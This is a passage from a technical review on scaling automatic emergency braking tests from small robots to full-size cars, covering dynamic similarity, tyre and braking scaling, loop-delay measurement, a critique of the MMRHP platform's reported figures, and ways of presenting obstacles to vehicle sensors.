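If the robot's delay stays at 0.3 seconds, it travels 1.32 m before the brakes take hold and needs 2.52 m in total to stop, about 56% too much. Multiplied by ten, this is the stopping distance of a car with a delay of 0.95 seconds. The test would produce a spurious failure, because the robot would hit an obstacle 2 m away while the car would stop well short of one at 20 m. If the robot's delay is too short, the test can produce a missed failure.

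Time limits inside the function have to shrink as well. On a 1:10 robot, the automatic emergency braking (AEB) function of Betschinske and Peters would need its time to collision (TTC) threshold for full braking reduced from 0.6 to 0.19 seconds, and the time a predicted collision must persist reduced from 0.3 to 0.095 seconds. A tester who doesn't want to change the product's code can instead multiply its input distances by 10 and input speeds by 3.16, and run the software's clock 3.16 times as fast. The computer then has to finish a 100-millisecond cycle in 32 milliseconds.

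### A slow indoor robot

Suppose an indoor robot with a wheelbase of 0.25 m drives at 0.6 m/s. A car's wheelbase of 2.7 m is 10.8 times as long, so the corresponding speed is √10.8 times as high, which is 1.97 m/s, or about 7 km/h. For 0.6 m/s to correspond to 50 km/h in the car, the robot would need a wheelbase of 5 mm.

A robot travelling at 0.6 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² stops in just over 2 cm. If its delay is 0.3 seconds, it rolls 18 cm before it starts braking, so the delay accounts for nearly nine tenths of the stopping distance. Such a test can reveal a slow computer, but almost any brake would pass it.

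A slow robot can stand in for a fast car as long as the claim doesn't involve grip. Gravity affects braking through the tyres and the shift of weight between the axles. If the tester only wants to know whether the logic requests braking in time, the right-hand side of the formula needs only two ratios, v²/(aL) and a·t/v, and the robot can brake much more gently than the car.

Verma and colleagues similarly left time unscaled. Their 1:13 car represents an HMMWV, a heavy military vehicle, and drives at about one thirteenth of that vehicle's speed. They wanted to use several such cars to test collision avoidance at junctions. A miniature engine and gearbox were not available, so a processor on the car simulates both and sets the torque of an electric motor accordingly. The table compares this approach with the other options for the 50 km/h stop at a scale of 1:10.

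| | Car | Robot with the car's deceleration | Robot with the car's times | Robot at 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 13.9 m/s | 4.39 m/s | 1.39 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| Delay | 0.30 s | 0.095 s | 0.30 s | 0.69 s |
| Deceleration | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² | 0.15 m/s² |
| Stopping distance | 16.2 m | 1.62 m | 1.62 m | 1.62 m |
| TTC for full braking | 0.6 s | 0.19 s | 0.6 s | 1.39 s |
| a/g | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.015 |

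Keeping the car's times is convenient because the computer doesn't have to run faster and the TTC thresholds stay the same. However, the robot then uses only a tenth of the grip that the car would use (last row), so its wheels never come close to locking. The laboratory of Zhang and colleagues, where a 7 m floor represents 70 m of simulated town, also belongs in this column unless the simulator changes the time scale.

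Verma and colleagues tested their car in a corridor at 30, 40 and 50% throttle. The root-mean-square difference between its speed and the simulated speed was 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11 m/s, or about 0.7 to 1.4 m/s in the full-size vehicle. The car started late and needed a push, which they attribute to friction in its drivetrain. They call the match "sufficient to prove dynamic similitude", but they did not test a real HMMWV. The runs show that the small car roughly follows a set of equations when it accelerates, but none of them included an emergency stop.

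### What does not shrink with the robot

A neural network takes as long to process an image on a small robot as on a car with the same computer. The racing car software, which has an end-to-end delay of 277 milliseconds, would need to respond in 88 milliseconds on a 1:10 robot that brakes at the car's rate. In practice the delay may grow because, as Li and colleagues point out, small platforms use lighter computers and sensors than full-size cars. The robot's lidar would also have to scan about 32 times a second instead of ten to reproduce the three-scan braking rule of Pan and colleagues.

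Some sensor properties scale automatically. An object one tenth as wide at one tenth of the distance fills the same angle, so it covers as many camera pixels as the original. But errors in measured distance don't shrink. A lidar error of 3 cm hardly matters when a car is 16 m from an obstacle, but on a 1:10 robot it corresponds to 30 cm at full scale. A sensor's wavelength also stays the same. A typical car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, so a model car with details one tenth of the size can reflect the signal quite differently from a real car.

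Braking must build up 3.16 times as fast on the robot as on the car. The brake model of Pan and colleagues adds about 0.35 seconds, so the robot's brake should add about 0.11 seconds. An electric drive motor may be quicker than that, as on ZeloS, while a hobby brake may be slower or hardly respond to small commands. Patil (2003), in *Anti-lock Brake System Re-design and Control Prototyping*, worked on a 1:5 model Porsche after two earlier theses had reported unsatisfactory anti-lock braking with it. The brakes had a dead zone, in which small commands had no effect, and a limit beyond which larger commands added nothing. The test could not show much about the anti-lock logic until Patil redesigned the parts responsible and added a compensator to speed up the response.

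Patil's braking controllers regulate slip, which is the difference between the car's speed and the speed of the tyre's surface, divided by the car's speed. One controller switches the brakes when slip reaches 0.1 and 0.25. Because slip is a ratio, these limits need no conversion for a vehicle of a different size, but the maximum brake torque depends on the vehicle. Patil derived the full-size version on paper and did not test it on a full-size car.

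A braking vehicle also shifts weight from its rear axle to its front axle. If h is the height of its centre of gravity, the shifted fraction of its weight is (a/g)·(h/L). At the same deceleration, a robot and a car shift the same fraction only if they have the same h/L. Patil's car has a centre of gravity 0.07 m above the ground and a wheelbase of 0.46 m, so at 8 m/s² about 12% of its weight moves forward. In a full-size car with a centre of gravity at 0.55 m and a wheelbase of 2.7 m, about 17% does. The full-size car's front brakes can therefore provide more of the braking force, and its rear wheels lock sooner. Patil measured the height of the centre of gravity but did not include it in the list of ratios. Brennan (2004), in *Similarity Conditions For Comparing Closed Loop Vehicle Roll And Pitch Dynamics*, warns that models which leave out pitch and roll may be unsuitable for emergency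 manoeuvres.

Tyres are the hardest part to scale. In *Dimensionless Analysis of Tire Characteristics for Vehicle Dynamics Studies*, Alleyne and Polley (2004) pressed four sizes of air-filled model-aircraft tyre onto a treadmill and measured their forces at different angles and loads. The force curves had nearly the same shape as those of car tyres, but the small tyres' tall, flexible sidewalls made them less stiff in cornering. They matched car tyres only after a correction for sidewall height.

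The friction of these tyres also varied with size, load and speed. For the smallest tyre, the maximum sideways force fell from about 1.07 to 0.90 times the load as the load rose from 20 to 70 N. Fitting a heavier battery to a robot may therefore change its friction coefficient. Alleyne and Polley concentrate on cornering, so their results support scaling steering better than scaling braking. They also deliberately chose air-filled tyres. Maloney (2013), in *Development of a small scale tire for vehicle dynamics research*, considers the usual radio-control hobby tyres a poor match for full-size ones.

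A low-friction floor can invalidate the conversion between robot and car, even with good tyres. In *A feedback linearisation algorithm for single-track models with structural stability properties*, Bascetta, Farina and colleagues (2020) drove a 1:10 car on carpet and cited the Pi theorem as a reason for using a small vehicle. Their friction coefficient was 0.25, which limits deceleration to about 2.5 m/s². From 4.39 m/s, the car would need 3.9 m for braking alone, instead of 1.2 m. Their experiments concern path following and their model ignores braking forces, but an AEB test on the same platform would be equivalent to one on a very slippery road.

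### Three vehicles sharing their braking data

If dimensionless ratios capture what matters in braking, data from one vehicle should predict how another stops. Therrien, Lecompte and Girard (2023) tested this in *Using the Buckingham π Theorem for Multi-System Transfer Learning* with three car-like robots: a 1:10 vehicle with a wheelbase of 0.345 m, a stretched version with 0.853 m, and a 1:5 vehicle with 0.475 m. Each made 540 stops, one for each combination of three surfaces, six speeds from 1 to 3.5 m/s, ten braking levels and three steering angles. Only the rear wheels braked. Cameras recorded where the vehicle stopped.

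The team then trained a machine-learning model to predict the final position and heading. One version received the data in ordinary units, and another received ratios such as a·L/v², g·L/v², the friction coefficient and the front weight divided by the rear weight. A third received those ratios plus two more that compare the available grip with the grip the manoeuvre requires.

In a simulation with simple, fully known physics, the ratios cut the average error in forward stopping position from 0.27 m to 0.02 m when a model trained on one vehicle predicted another. With the real vehicles, the error rose from 0.30 m to 0.38 m. For comparison, an ideal stop from 3.5 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 0.77 m, although the average also includes gentle stops several metres long. The sideways errors listed for the real vehicles are exactly the same as the simulated ones, presumably because of a copying mistake,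 so the 5% overall improvement that Therrien and colleagues report for the real vehicles is unreliable. Their conclusion that the ratios improved every tested scenario doesn't hold for forward distance.

Results were better when the data from all three vehicles were pooled. The ratios then made predictions 11% more accurate on average and reduced the forward error from 0.054 m to 0.051 m. With the grip ratios added, predictions were 28% more accurate on average and the forward error fell to 0.040 m. This test is much easier than predicting a new vehicle, because the training data included stops by the vehicle being predicted.

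Therrien and colleagues attribute the weaker real-world results to noisy measurements, complicated tyre behaviour and an incomplete list of quantities. The vehicles were also not dynamically similar. The front-to-rear weight ratio was 1.31 for the small vehicle, 1.00 for the large one and 0.43 for the stretched one. A model trained on a single vehicle has data for only one value of this ratio, so it cannot capture the ratio's effect, which is large with brakes on the rear wheels. The list of quantities also omitted the height of the centre of gravity. The study is good evidence that writing data as ratios does not make dissimilar vehicles similar, though even its largest vehicle was only 1:5 scale.

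### A model car matched to an electric truck

Kumari, Anand Ronald K. and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Scaled Setup for Experimental Study*, went further and modified a 1:10 radio-controlled car weighing 3.78 kg to match the Rivian R1T, an electric pick-up truck weighing 3,152 kg. They balanced the car on an edge to place its centre of gravity at the same fraction of the wheelbase as the truck's. They also hung it from two wires and timed its swings to determine how strongly it resists turning.

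The team wanted to measure how much energy lane changes use. Steering forces matter more than gravity for that, so the team based its conversion on the tyres' cornering stiffness, the sideways force per unit of angle between the tyre and its direction of travel. This gave a speed factor of 0.416 and a time factor of 0.248. The truck is 10.7 times as long as the model, so the gravity-based rule would give 0.306 for both.

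The difference has a large effect on braking. Under the tyre-based rule, accelerations must be 1.5 to 1.9 times as high on the model as on the truck, depending on the truck's tyre stiffness. To reproduce a truck braking at 8 m/s², the model would have to brake at 12 to 15 m/s², which ordinary tyres cannot deliver. The model's tyres are too stiff for its weight, so no single speed matches both the truck's cornering and its grip. The tyre stiffnesses are also assumed, at 90 N per radian for the model and 40,000 to 50,000 N per radian for the truck. The published speed factor fits the soft end of the truck's range, while the time factor fits the stiff end, so the two are inconsistent by about 10%.

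On a straight road about 150 m long, the model used more energy when it changed lanes every 20 m. Kumari and colleagues gave a simulated truck the model's motor efficiency, drivetrain damping and resistance to turning. The model's consumption then differed from the simulated truck's by 8 to 25%, which they consider acceptable. The model used 0.00127 to 0.00157 Wh per metre, more than twice the real truck's rated consumption, which is 0.00057 Wh per metre when converted to the model's scale. The rating comes from a different driving cycle, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

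The model has no brake pads, and the team did not use regenerative braking, so the study provides no evidence about emergency stops. It is still useful for AEB tests with slow robots because it reports that the motor needs about 400 revolutions per minute to start the car moving. That is roughly 0.17 m/s at the wheels. A robot that brakes from 0.6 m/s to represent a stop from 50 km/h would spend more than a quarter of its speed range below that speed.

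### When similarity justifies a conversion

The ratios that must match between robot and car depend on the claim, and the tester should calculate each one from measured values for both vehicles. Converting the moment of a braking request requires matching v²/(aL), a·t/v and every time limit in the function. Converting a full stopping distance also requires equal a/g, friction, h/L and weight distribution, and brakes that build up force over the same proportion of the total time. These ratios cannot be used to convert the distance at which a sensor detects a pedestrian.

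A test with one mismatched ratio can still be useful if the effect of the mismatch is simple and known. The robot with the 0.3-second delay stopped in 2.52 m. Its delay was 0.205 seconds too long, and it covered 0.90 m at constant speed in that time. Subtracting this gives the correct 1.62 m. A report should state that the corrected figure is partly calculated. The correction fails if the late response changed what the function did next, for example by making it skip partial braking.

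Tyre mismatches can rarely be corrected this way. If the robot's wheels lock on a smooth floor while the car's would keep rolling, no constant factor converts one stop into the other, because the robot is sliding and the car is not. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (2025) examined transfer between systems that are only approximately similar. Scaled controllers worked over a wider range of systems than unscaled ones, but they still had limits as the systems diverged. For an emergency stop, those limits depend on the vehicle and have to be measured.

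Before it pays for a test track, a laboratory can check whether its scaling omits an important quantity by repeating the stop on two robots of different sizes, with the calculated ratios kept equal. If one robot stops in five wheelbases and the other in seven, an important quantity is missing. Matching results are weaker evidence that the scaling is complete, since two robots with the same kind of hobby tyre can stop in the same number of wheelbases and still brake differently from a car.

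## Measuring delay, position and braking response in the test loop

To convert a robot's stop to a car's, testers need to measure the robot's delay, speed and deceleration. They should do this before they connect the system under test, because once everything runs together, they cannot tell from a recording whether the driving function, the radio link or the motor made the robot brake 0.1 seconds late.

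Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets the measurement requirements for full-size track tests. Laboratories record at least 100 times a second, give the car and the target a shared satellite time stamp, and measure position to 3 cm, speed to 0.1 km/h and acceleration to 0.1 m/s². For a dynamically similar 1:10 robot, the equivalent is at least 316 recordings a second, with position measured to 3 mm, speed to 0.03 km/h and acceleration still to 0.1 m/s².

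### One clock for all events

A delay is the difference between two times, so any offset between the clocks that record them causes an equal error in the result. If the simulator's clock runs 20 milliseconds ahead of the robot's, a message that takes 30 milliseconds appears to take 50 from robot to simulator and 10 from simulator to robot. *CATS-V2V* (2025), which describes a set of recordings made from two cars at once, calculates that an offset of 20 milliseconds misplaces an object by 40 cm at a relative speed of 72 km/h. The clocks used for those recordings agreed to within 1 millisecond.

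Delay is easiest to measure when one computer records every event. Where that is impossible, the tester has to synchronise the clocks of several computers. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) used two small computers to measure delays in a remotely driven car. With an ordinary internet time service, the clock error had averaged 0.3 to 0.4 milliseconds and could reach 4 milliseconds. With satellite receivers, it averaged 3 microseconds and never exceeded 13.

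Satellite time signals rarely reach an indoor laboratory, but the Precision Time Protocol, which synchronises clocks over a wired network, is a good substitute. *Boxi* (2025) reports clock offsets below 10 microseconds on one robot's computers, with rare outliers above 1 millisecond. Because of those outliers, testers should log the offset during every run, not just check it during setup.

If a device attaches its time stamp late, the recorded time is wrong even when the clocks are perfect. *FoMo* (2026), a dataset for robot navigation in a forest, reports delays of 56 and 60 milliseconds for its two motion sensors. To check a camera, the team filmed a stream of barcodes, each containing the time a computer generated it. The delay is the camera's time stamp minus the time in the barcode, corrected for the time needed to draw the barcode.

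### An independent record of position

The robot's own position estimate is part of the loop, so the tester needs a second source to check it. If the wheels lock during braking, for example, wheel sensors indicate that the robot has stopped while it is still sliding.

Many laboratories measure position with cameras or virtual-reality trackers. In *Measurement Accuracy of the HTC VIVE Tracker 3.0 Compared to Vicon System*, Merker, Pastel and colleagues (2023) attached consumer trackers to a cyclist on a stationary bicycle and compared them with a professional camera system. At 80 pedal turns a minute, the two systems differed by about 10 mm at the knee and 11 mm at the ankle. The difference grew by roughly 5 mm at the knee and 10 mm at the ankle when the cyclist sped up to 120 turns, and again by the same amounts at 160. An accuracy figure obtained with a stationary tracker is therefore too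 optimistic for a moving robot.

The trackers also delivered about 86.9 readings a second instead of the configured 90. A tester who calculated time by counting readings would be out by a second after half a minute.

Speed and deceleration are harder to measure than position. If two positions taken 20 milliseconds apart each have an independent error of 10 mm, the speed calculated from them is typically wrong by about 0.7 m/s. Smoothing reduces this error, but a filter that runs live also delays the signal. Euro NCAP's laboratories smooth the acceleration data after the test, with a filter that does not shift events in time. They find when the car first brakes harder than 3 m/s², then go back to when deceleration first passed 1 m/s² and count that moment as the activation of automatic emergency braking (AEB). If a 1:10 robot's manoeuvres last as long as the car's, the robot brakes at only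 0.8 m/s², so this method would detect no activation unless the tester divided both thresholds by ten.

### The delay of each link

A delay budget lists every delay between an event and the vehicle's response. Published descriptions often lack the numbers needed for one. In *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026) connect small robots to a simulator over a dedicated Wi-Fi network. In their design description, they call the communication low-latency but give no figure.

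A tester can measure the delay through a whole chain without modifying its software. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* did this by filming both the person on the bicycle simulator and the image shown to the vehicle's camera at 240 frames a second, then counting the frames between each action and its effect on the image. Over ten repetitions, the front brake's delay averaged 198 milliseconds and ranged from 158 to 217. The virtual cyclist's arm lagged by 89 milliseconds when raised and 188 when lowered, so the overall average of 138 describes neither movement well.

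Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, recommend publishing the full distribution of delays, or at least the 95th and 99th percentiles, because rare long delays often determine whether a racing car stays stable. They base this on experience in the field and present no new measurements. Even so, rare long delays clearly matter for emergency braking, because a stop depends on a handful of messages. If the one carrying the brake request is late, the vehicle keeps travelling for the whole delay.

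The average delays of the links add up to the average total delay, but adding their 95th percentiles usually overstates the 95th percentile of the total. If two independent links are each unusually slow in 5% of cases, both are slow together in only 0.25%. The tester should therefore also measure the total delay directly.

The measuring equipment has its own delay. Provost and colleagues checked theirs by mounting both motion sensors on the same steering wheel, so the true delay between them was zero. The equipment measured 3.5 milliseconds on average and 7.4 at most. That error hardly matters for the delays of roughly 500 milliseconds they measured over mobile networks, but it would be serious for a link with a delay of 9 milliseconds.

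Some rigs remove a delay that the car will have. In *From Code to Road*, Wu, Kirchner and colleagues (2026) put an electric Volkswagen van on a test bench and connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each simulation step waits until the driving software has finished, so slow computing adds no delay in the simulation. The team chose this because they assumed future hardware will be fast enough.

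Their emergency-braking test also used a real camera, which captured five images a second. If a person steps out just after one image, up to 0.2 seconds pass before the next, as long as the worst-case wait for ZeloS's planner. The delay before braking depended on the image rate. It also rose when the car-following software ran on the same computer, so a delay measured on an idle computer is of little use in a budget.

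### Step tests of steering, speed and braking

In a step test, the tester suddenly changes one command and records what the vehicle does. Three values describe the response:

- Dead time is the time from the command to the start of the response.
- Time to 90% response runs from the command until the vehicle has completed 90% of the final change.
- Gain is the final change divided by the commanded change.

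Many responses fit a simple curve. If u is the commanded change, K the gain, L the dead time and τ a time constant, the response after the dead time is

y(t) = K·u·(1 − e^(−(t − L)/τ))

and the time to 90% is L + 2.3τ. For the brake model of Pan and colleagues (L = 0.2 s, τ = 0.15 s), that is about 0.55 seconds. The gain matters just as much. If a robot brakes at 6 m/s² when the function demands 8, its gain is 0.75, and the 12 m that the car in the earlier example needs for braking becomes 16 m at the car's scale.

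The result can depend on the vehicle's state when the step begins. In *DrivingBench* (2026), AI models drove a real Toyota Corolla. Its steering took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a change when the car was rolling and 4.0 seconds from rest, because the power steering turns the wheels only once the car moves. Testers should therefore start a braking step from the speeds their claim covers, and repeat it from partial braking if the function brakes in stages.

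A speed step cannot replace a braking step. If a robot accepts only speed commands and follows the curve above, its speed falls gradually after the function commands zero, and it travels v·(L + τ) before it stops. That distance doubles when the speed doubles, whereas a car's braking distance quadruples. A tester could tune such a robot to match the car at one speed, but its stopping distance would be wrong at every other speed.

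### MMRHP as a worked case

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) published results for most of these checks in *MMRHP*, which makes their platform unusually easy to judge. A 1:28 scale car drives on a 4.2 m by 4.2 m floor, and a Vive tracker reports its position about 50 times a second. CARLA moves a virtual copy of the car and generates sensor data. Autoware, an open-source driving program, computes the commands that go back to the car by radio.

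The team calibrated the tracker against two laser distance sensors and reduced its root-mean-square position error to 10.27 mm, with a 95th percentile of 22 mm. The team reports an improvement of about 43.5% over a standard method, but that method's published error of 16.85 mm implies 39%. The data came from filtered, steady readings, and the test points were a random sample from the same session as the calibration points. The error while driving is probably larger, as the bicycle measurements of Merker and colleagues suggest. Even 10.27 mm corresponds to 29 cm at full size, about ten times what Euro NCAP allows.

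Li, Hu and colleagues recorded 1,860 delay samples without Autoware connected. The link from tracker to simulated sensors took 36.6 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 23.5 milliseconds. The command link back to the car took 8.6 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 milliseconds. They split the slower link into stages and found that CARLA's simulation step caused nearly all the variation. Despite this variation, the abstract describes the combined delay of about 45 milliseconds as a "stable" baseline.

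That sum leaves out the delay before the software receives a position. At 50 readings a second, the latest position may already be 20 milliseconds old, and the tracker also needs time to compute it. Niehorster, Li and Lappe (2017), in *The Accuracy and Precision of Position and Orientation Tracking*, measured 22 milliseconds from movement to display for an older Vive headset. That figure includes the display's delay, so it gives only a rough idea of the missing delay.

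The step tests produced these values:

| | Steering | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dead time, average | 7.2 ms | 23.6 ms |
| Dead time, 95th percentile | 35.2 ms | 92.3 ms |
| Time to 90% response | 0.85 s | 0.53 s |
| Gain, median | 0.26 | 2.11 |

The average dead time for steering is shorter than the 8.6 milliseconds of the command link and far shorter than the interval between tracker readings. A fitted curve can estimate values between readings, but hardly to the nearest millisecond. The time to 90% for steering covers the whole turn of the car's body, so it is a poor measure of the steering motor alone.

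With a speed gain of 2.11, the car changes its speed by more than twice the commanded amount. A tester who commands 0.5 m/s gets about 1.06 m/s unless the driving software corrects the error. At constant deceleration, the braking distance would then be 4.5 times as long as planned. Li, Hu and colleagues propose rescaling the commands but do not report doing so before testing Autoware. They also do not report a separate step test of braking.

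### The limit between 20 and 40 milliseconds

After measuring the platform, the team had Autoware follow a fixed route and delayed its commands by 0, 10, 20, 40, 60 or 80 milliseconds. The root-mean-square distance from the route stayed near 0.5 m for delays up to 20 milliseconds, then rose to 19.35 m at 40 milliseconds, when the car failed to get round a corner. The team tested no delays in between, so the limit could lie anywhere from just above 20 to 40 milliseconds.

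An error of 19 m would not fit on a floor 4.2 m wide, so these distances must be in metres of the simulated town. If the town has the same 1:28 scale as the car, the average baseline error of 0.25 m corresponds to 9 mm on the floor, which is no larger than the tracker's error. The baseline is therefore weak evidence of how accurately Autoware steers.

Another problem is that the baseline table gives an average error of 0.2539 m, which is higher than its 95th percentile of 0.2262 m. This is possible only if a few values are extreme, and here the worst 5% would have to average at least 0.78 m. The same figure of 0.2539 m appears in the text as a root-mean-square error, but the average and standard deviation in the table would give 0.33 m. The delay experiment shows about 0.5 m for the same task with no added delay. At least one of these figures is probably a mistake, so the baseline is unsuitable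 as a reference until the team clarifies it.

The jump from 0.5 to 19 m is much too large for such errors to explain. Its interpretation is the weak point. Li, Hu and colleagues conclude that Autoware fails when the total end-to-end delay reaches about 49 milliseconds. That number appears to be the 40 milliseconds they added plus the 8.6 of the command link. Their own definition of the total also includes the link from tracker to simulated sensors and Autoware's computing time, which averaged 15.5 milliseconds:

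40 + 8.6 + 36.6 + 15.5 = 100.7 milliseconds

The last run that worked had 20 milliseconds of added delay, for a total of about 81. The limit for this task is therefore between roughly 81 and 101 milliseconds, plus the unmeasured tracker delay. An engineer who took 49 milliseconds as the requirement for a new rig would spend money on speed that the task doesn't need. The mistake also undermines the team's explanation of a later test, which was that Autoware drove safely through a junction because its delay stayed within 49 milliseconds. The complete loop takes about 61 milliseconds on average, even with no added delay.

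The team also infers that Autoware tolerates moderate jitter (variation in the delay). The experiment added only constant delays, so it did not test this, although the platform's own delay varied in every run.

None of these results sets a delay limit for emergency braking. In simulated lane keeping with a delayed camera image, *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found that instability first appeared in the sections that required the most steering. A late steering correction leaves the car farther off course, so the next correction must be larger, and it also comes late. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving and Racing* (2022) shows the consequence in another simulation, where a controller that ignored delay overshot while avoiding an obstacle and collided. In a straight emergency stop, errors don't build up this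 way as long as the function keeps braking. Each additional millisecond of delay adds the same distance to the stop, and the verdict changes from pass to fail when the spare distance is used up.

In the junction test on MMRHP, Autoware drove among five simulated vehicles for 98 seconds, with a minimum time to collision (TTC) of 1.06 seconds and a minimum distance of 5.05 m. At the tightest moment, it drove through a gap in the crossing traffic. The test included no emergency stop in front of an obstacle, so it provides no braking request, deceleration or stopping distance to compare with a car's.

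### From delay to distance

The distance a vehicle travels during a delay is the delay multiplied by its speed. At 50 km/h, the 45 milliseconds of delay in MMRHP's two links correspond to 0.63 m. This applies to a full-size vehicle and to a small robot that keeps the car's times. On a dynamically similar 1:10 robot, 45 milliseconds correspond to 142 milliseconds in the car, during which the car travels about 2 m.

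| Delay in the loop | Average | Cost at 50 km/h, car's times | Cost at 50 km/h, dynamically similar 1:10 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command link | 8.6 ms | 0.12 m | 0.38 m |
| Tracker to simulated sensors | 36.6 ms | 0.51 m | 1.61 m |
| Both links | 45.2 ms | 0.63 m | 1.98 m |
| Both links and Autoware | 60.6 ms | 0.84 m | 2.66 m |

The last two columns show what would happen if another laboratory used a loop with MMRHP's delays. The effect of variation in the delay grows in the same way. One standard deviation of the slower link's delay, 23.5 milliseconds, corresponds to 0.33 m with the car's times and 1.03 m on the dynamically similar robot. Identical runs near the limit could then pass one time and fail another, even though the function behaved the same.

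Only the difference between the rig's delay and the car's affects the test verdict, because a production camera also needs time to capture and transmit an image. If the camera takes 50 milliseconds, a simulated sensor link that takes 36.6 milliseconds is 13.4 milliseconds too fast, and it would be wrong to count all 36.6 milliseconds as error.

Suppose a car stops in 16.2 m and the test rig has 45 milliseconds more delay than the car. If the rig runs on the same time scale as the car, it needs 16.8 m to stop, so it wrongly records a failure when the obstacle is between 16.2 and 16.8 m away. Its results are correct at all other distances. On a dynamically similar 1:10 robot, the same extra delay produces wrong results from 16.2 to 18.2 m, converted to full scale.

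A simulator that waits for the software, like the one used by Wu and colleagues, makes the test miss failures instead. If the production computer takes 150 milliseconds longer than the simulation accounts for, the rig records a pass for obstacles between 16.2 and 18.3 m away, even though the car would hit them.

### Correcting and reporting the delay

If a rig responds faster than the car, the tester can easily correct it by adding the missing delay before the test. During this delay, the robot should keep following its previous command, as the simulated car did in *SWIFT*. If the motor switched off instead, the robot would start slowing down early.

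If the rig's delay is longer than the car's, the tester needs faster hardware or a way to correct the measured stopping distance. One correction is to repeat the stop with several added delays and plot stopping distance against delay. For a straight stop from constant speed, the points should form a line whose slope equals the speed. The tester can then extend the line back to the car's delay and read off the corrected distance. If the points bend away from the line, the delay has changed what the driving function does, and the correction is invalid.

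Software can also predict where the robot is now from its last known position and motion. In a simulation of remote driving between obstacles, *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) cancelled the effect of a 500-millisecond round-trip delay this way. Prediction is harder during emergency braking, because assuming constant speed gives a position error of ½·a·t², which is 1 m after half a second of braking at 8 m/s². Over 45 milliseconds the error is less than 1 cm, so prediction is a reasonable remedy for short delays. The prediction software becomes part of the rig, so it needs its own test.

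The test report should give the average, 95th and 99th percentiles and maximum delay for each link and for the total, along with the number of samples and the computing load. It should also state where each measurement starts and ends, since this was the problem with the 49-millisecond figure. For each run, the remaining distance to the obstacle is more informative than a pass or fail result alone. If the delay is uncertain by 20 milliseconds, a car that brakes from 50 km/h and stops 0.2 m short of the obstacle has not clearly passed, because at that speed it travels 0.28 m in 20 milliseconds.

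## Presenting obstacles to cameras, radar and lidar

A delay correction is useful only if the system under test receives a realistic obstacle. On the road, a pedestrian reflects light and radio waves, which travel through the air and the windscreen or bumper to a sensor. The sensor turns them into raw data, such as an image. Detection software converts the raw data into an object list, which the braking logic uses. The list gives each object's type, position and speed.

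A tester can insert an artificial obstacle at any of several points in this chain. The test skips everything before that point, so it cannot reveal faults there.

| Method | Where the obstacle enters | What the test bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Object list | After the detection software | The physical object, the air, the sensor and detection |
| Raw data injection | Behind the image sensor or antenna | The physical object, the air, the windscreen or bumper, and the lens and sensor chip or antenna |
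| Screen or radar echo generator | In front of the sensor | The physical object and the space between it and the sensor |
| Mixed reality | In the live sensor data | The virtual object's path to the sensor, but not the background's |
| Soft target on a robot | On the test track | Nothing in the sensing chain, but the object is a dummy |

### Object lists

In *Robotized Test Setup for Autonomous Driving*, Bodduluri and Jagadeepan (2018) sent virtual objects to the safety computer of a Volvo test car. A desktop simulation calculated each object's position, height and speed. An interface put these values into the messages that the car's radar and camera normally send over its internal data network. The safety computer responded with a collision warning and a request to brake.

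This is a cheap, repeatable way to test braking logic. It cannot show whether the camera would miss a pedestrian in a dark coat, because the list already contains the pedestrian. Test equipment maker dSPACE explains in *Is this Real-Life?* that such lists contain ideal data and that testers can add random measurement noise to them. The noise helps, but it includes only the kinds of error the tester thought of.

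Testers easily forget broken tracks, in which real detection software may lose a pedestrian for a moment and then list the same person as a new object. If a function brakes only after a predicted collision has persisted for 0.3 seconds, a broken track can restart the count, and a car at 50 km/h then travels up to 4.2 m farther before it brakes.

### Raw sensor data

Raw data injection keeps the detection software in the test. For a camera, the simulator computes an image and sends it by cable in the image sensor's format. Production computers often reject such input because they check whether their camera is working. According to NI's *Closing a Critical Coverage Gap in ADAS/AD Camera Validation* (2023), equipment that imitates the image sensor can satisfy these checks. Without such equipment, a laboratory may need a special software build, which means it no longer tests the exact product.

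The simulator also has to reproduce the camera's exposure, colours and lens distortion. In AutoSens' *Interview with Marc Haselhoff*, a manager at the simulation company IPG Automotive warns against tuning these settings until a known fault reappears. The fault may then come from sensor characteristics that no real camera has.

*Autonomous Driving Monocular Camera Calibration Based on Camera Raw Data Injection* (2022) compared the distances to stationary objects that a camera system measured from injected images with those it measured in a real vehicle. The average similarity was over 90% in the nearest three lanes. If that means an error of up to 10%, an object 30 m away could appear 3 m too near or too far, a distance the vehicle covers in about 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h.

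Lidar and radar need their own models of every surface, since a coat that looks black to a camera may reflect a lidar's near-infrared light well. *VIVID* (Aust, Amano and colleagues, 2023) describes a German-Japanese project that built such models. On a Japanese proving ground, the project's simulated lidar differed from a real one by 8.83% in the number of points and 8.90% in average intensity. For cameras, simulated and real brightness agreed to within about 20%. Changes in background light alone made the real measurements vary by that much, so a closer comparison would prove little.

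Even perfect raw data cannot reveal dirt on the windscreen, glare inside the lens or a bent camera bracket. A tester can simulate these faults, but must first decide what they look like.

### A screen in front of the camera

Showing obstacles on a screen includes the camera's real lens and image sensor in the test, but the picture must have the right geometry and brightness. *RETINA* (2024) describes a bench for spacecraft cameras that uses two lens assemblies to match the size of the screen image to the camera's field of view. Without such lenses, a camera focused on a distant road may show a nearby screen out of focus. A stereo camera calculates distance from the difference between two views, so with a single flat screen it measures the distance to the screen instead of the simulated distance to the pedestrian.

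Haselhoff says the method works "surprisingly well" for functional tests, but lists several faults that matter in performance tests. Displays cannot reproduce the contrast of real sunlight. Their pixels take time to change, so one object may briefly appear as several and trigger unnecessary braking. The camera may also capture an image while the display is changing, so the image contains strips of different pictures.

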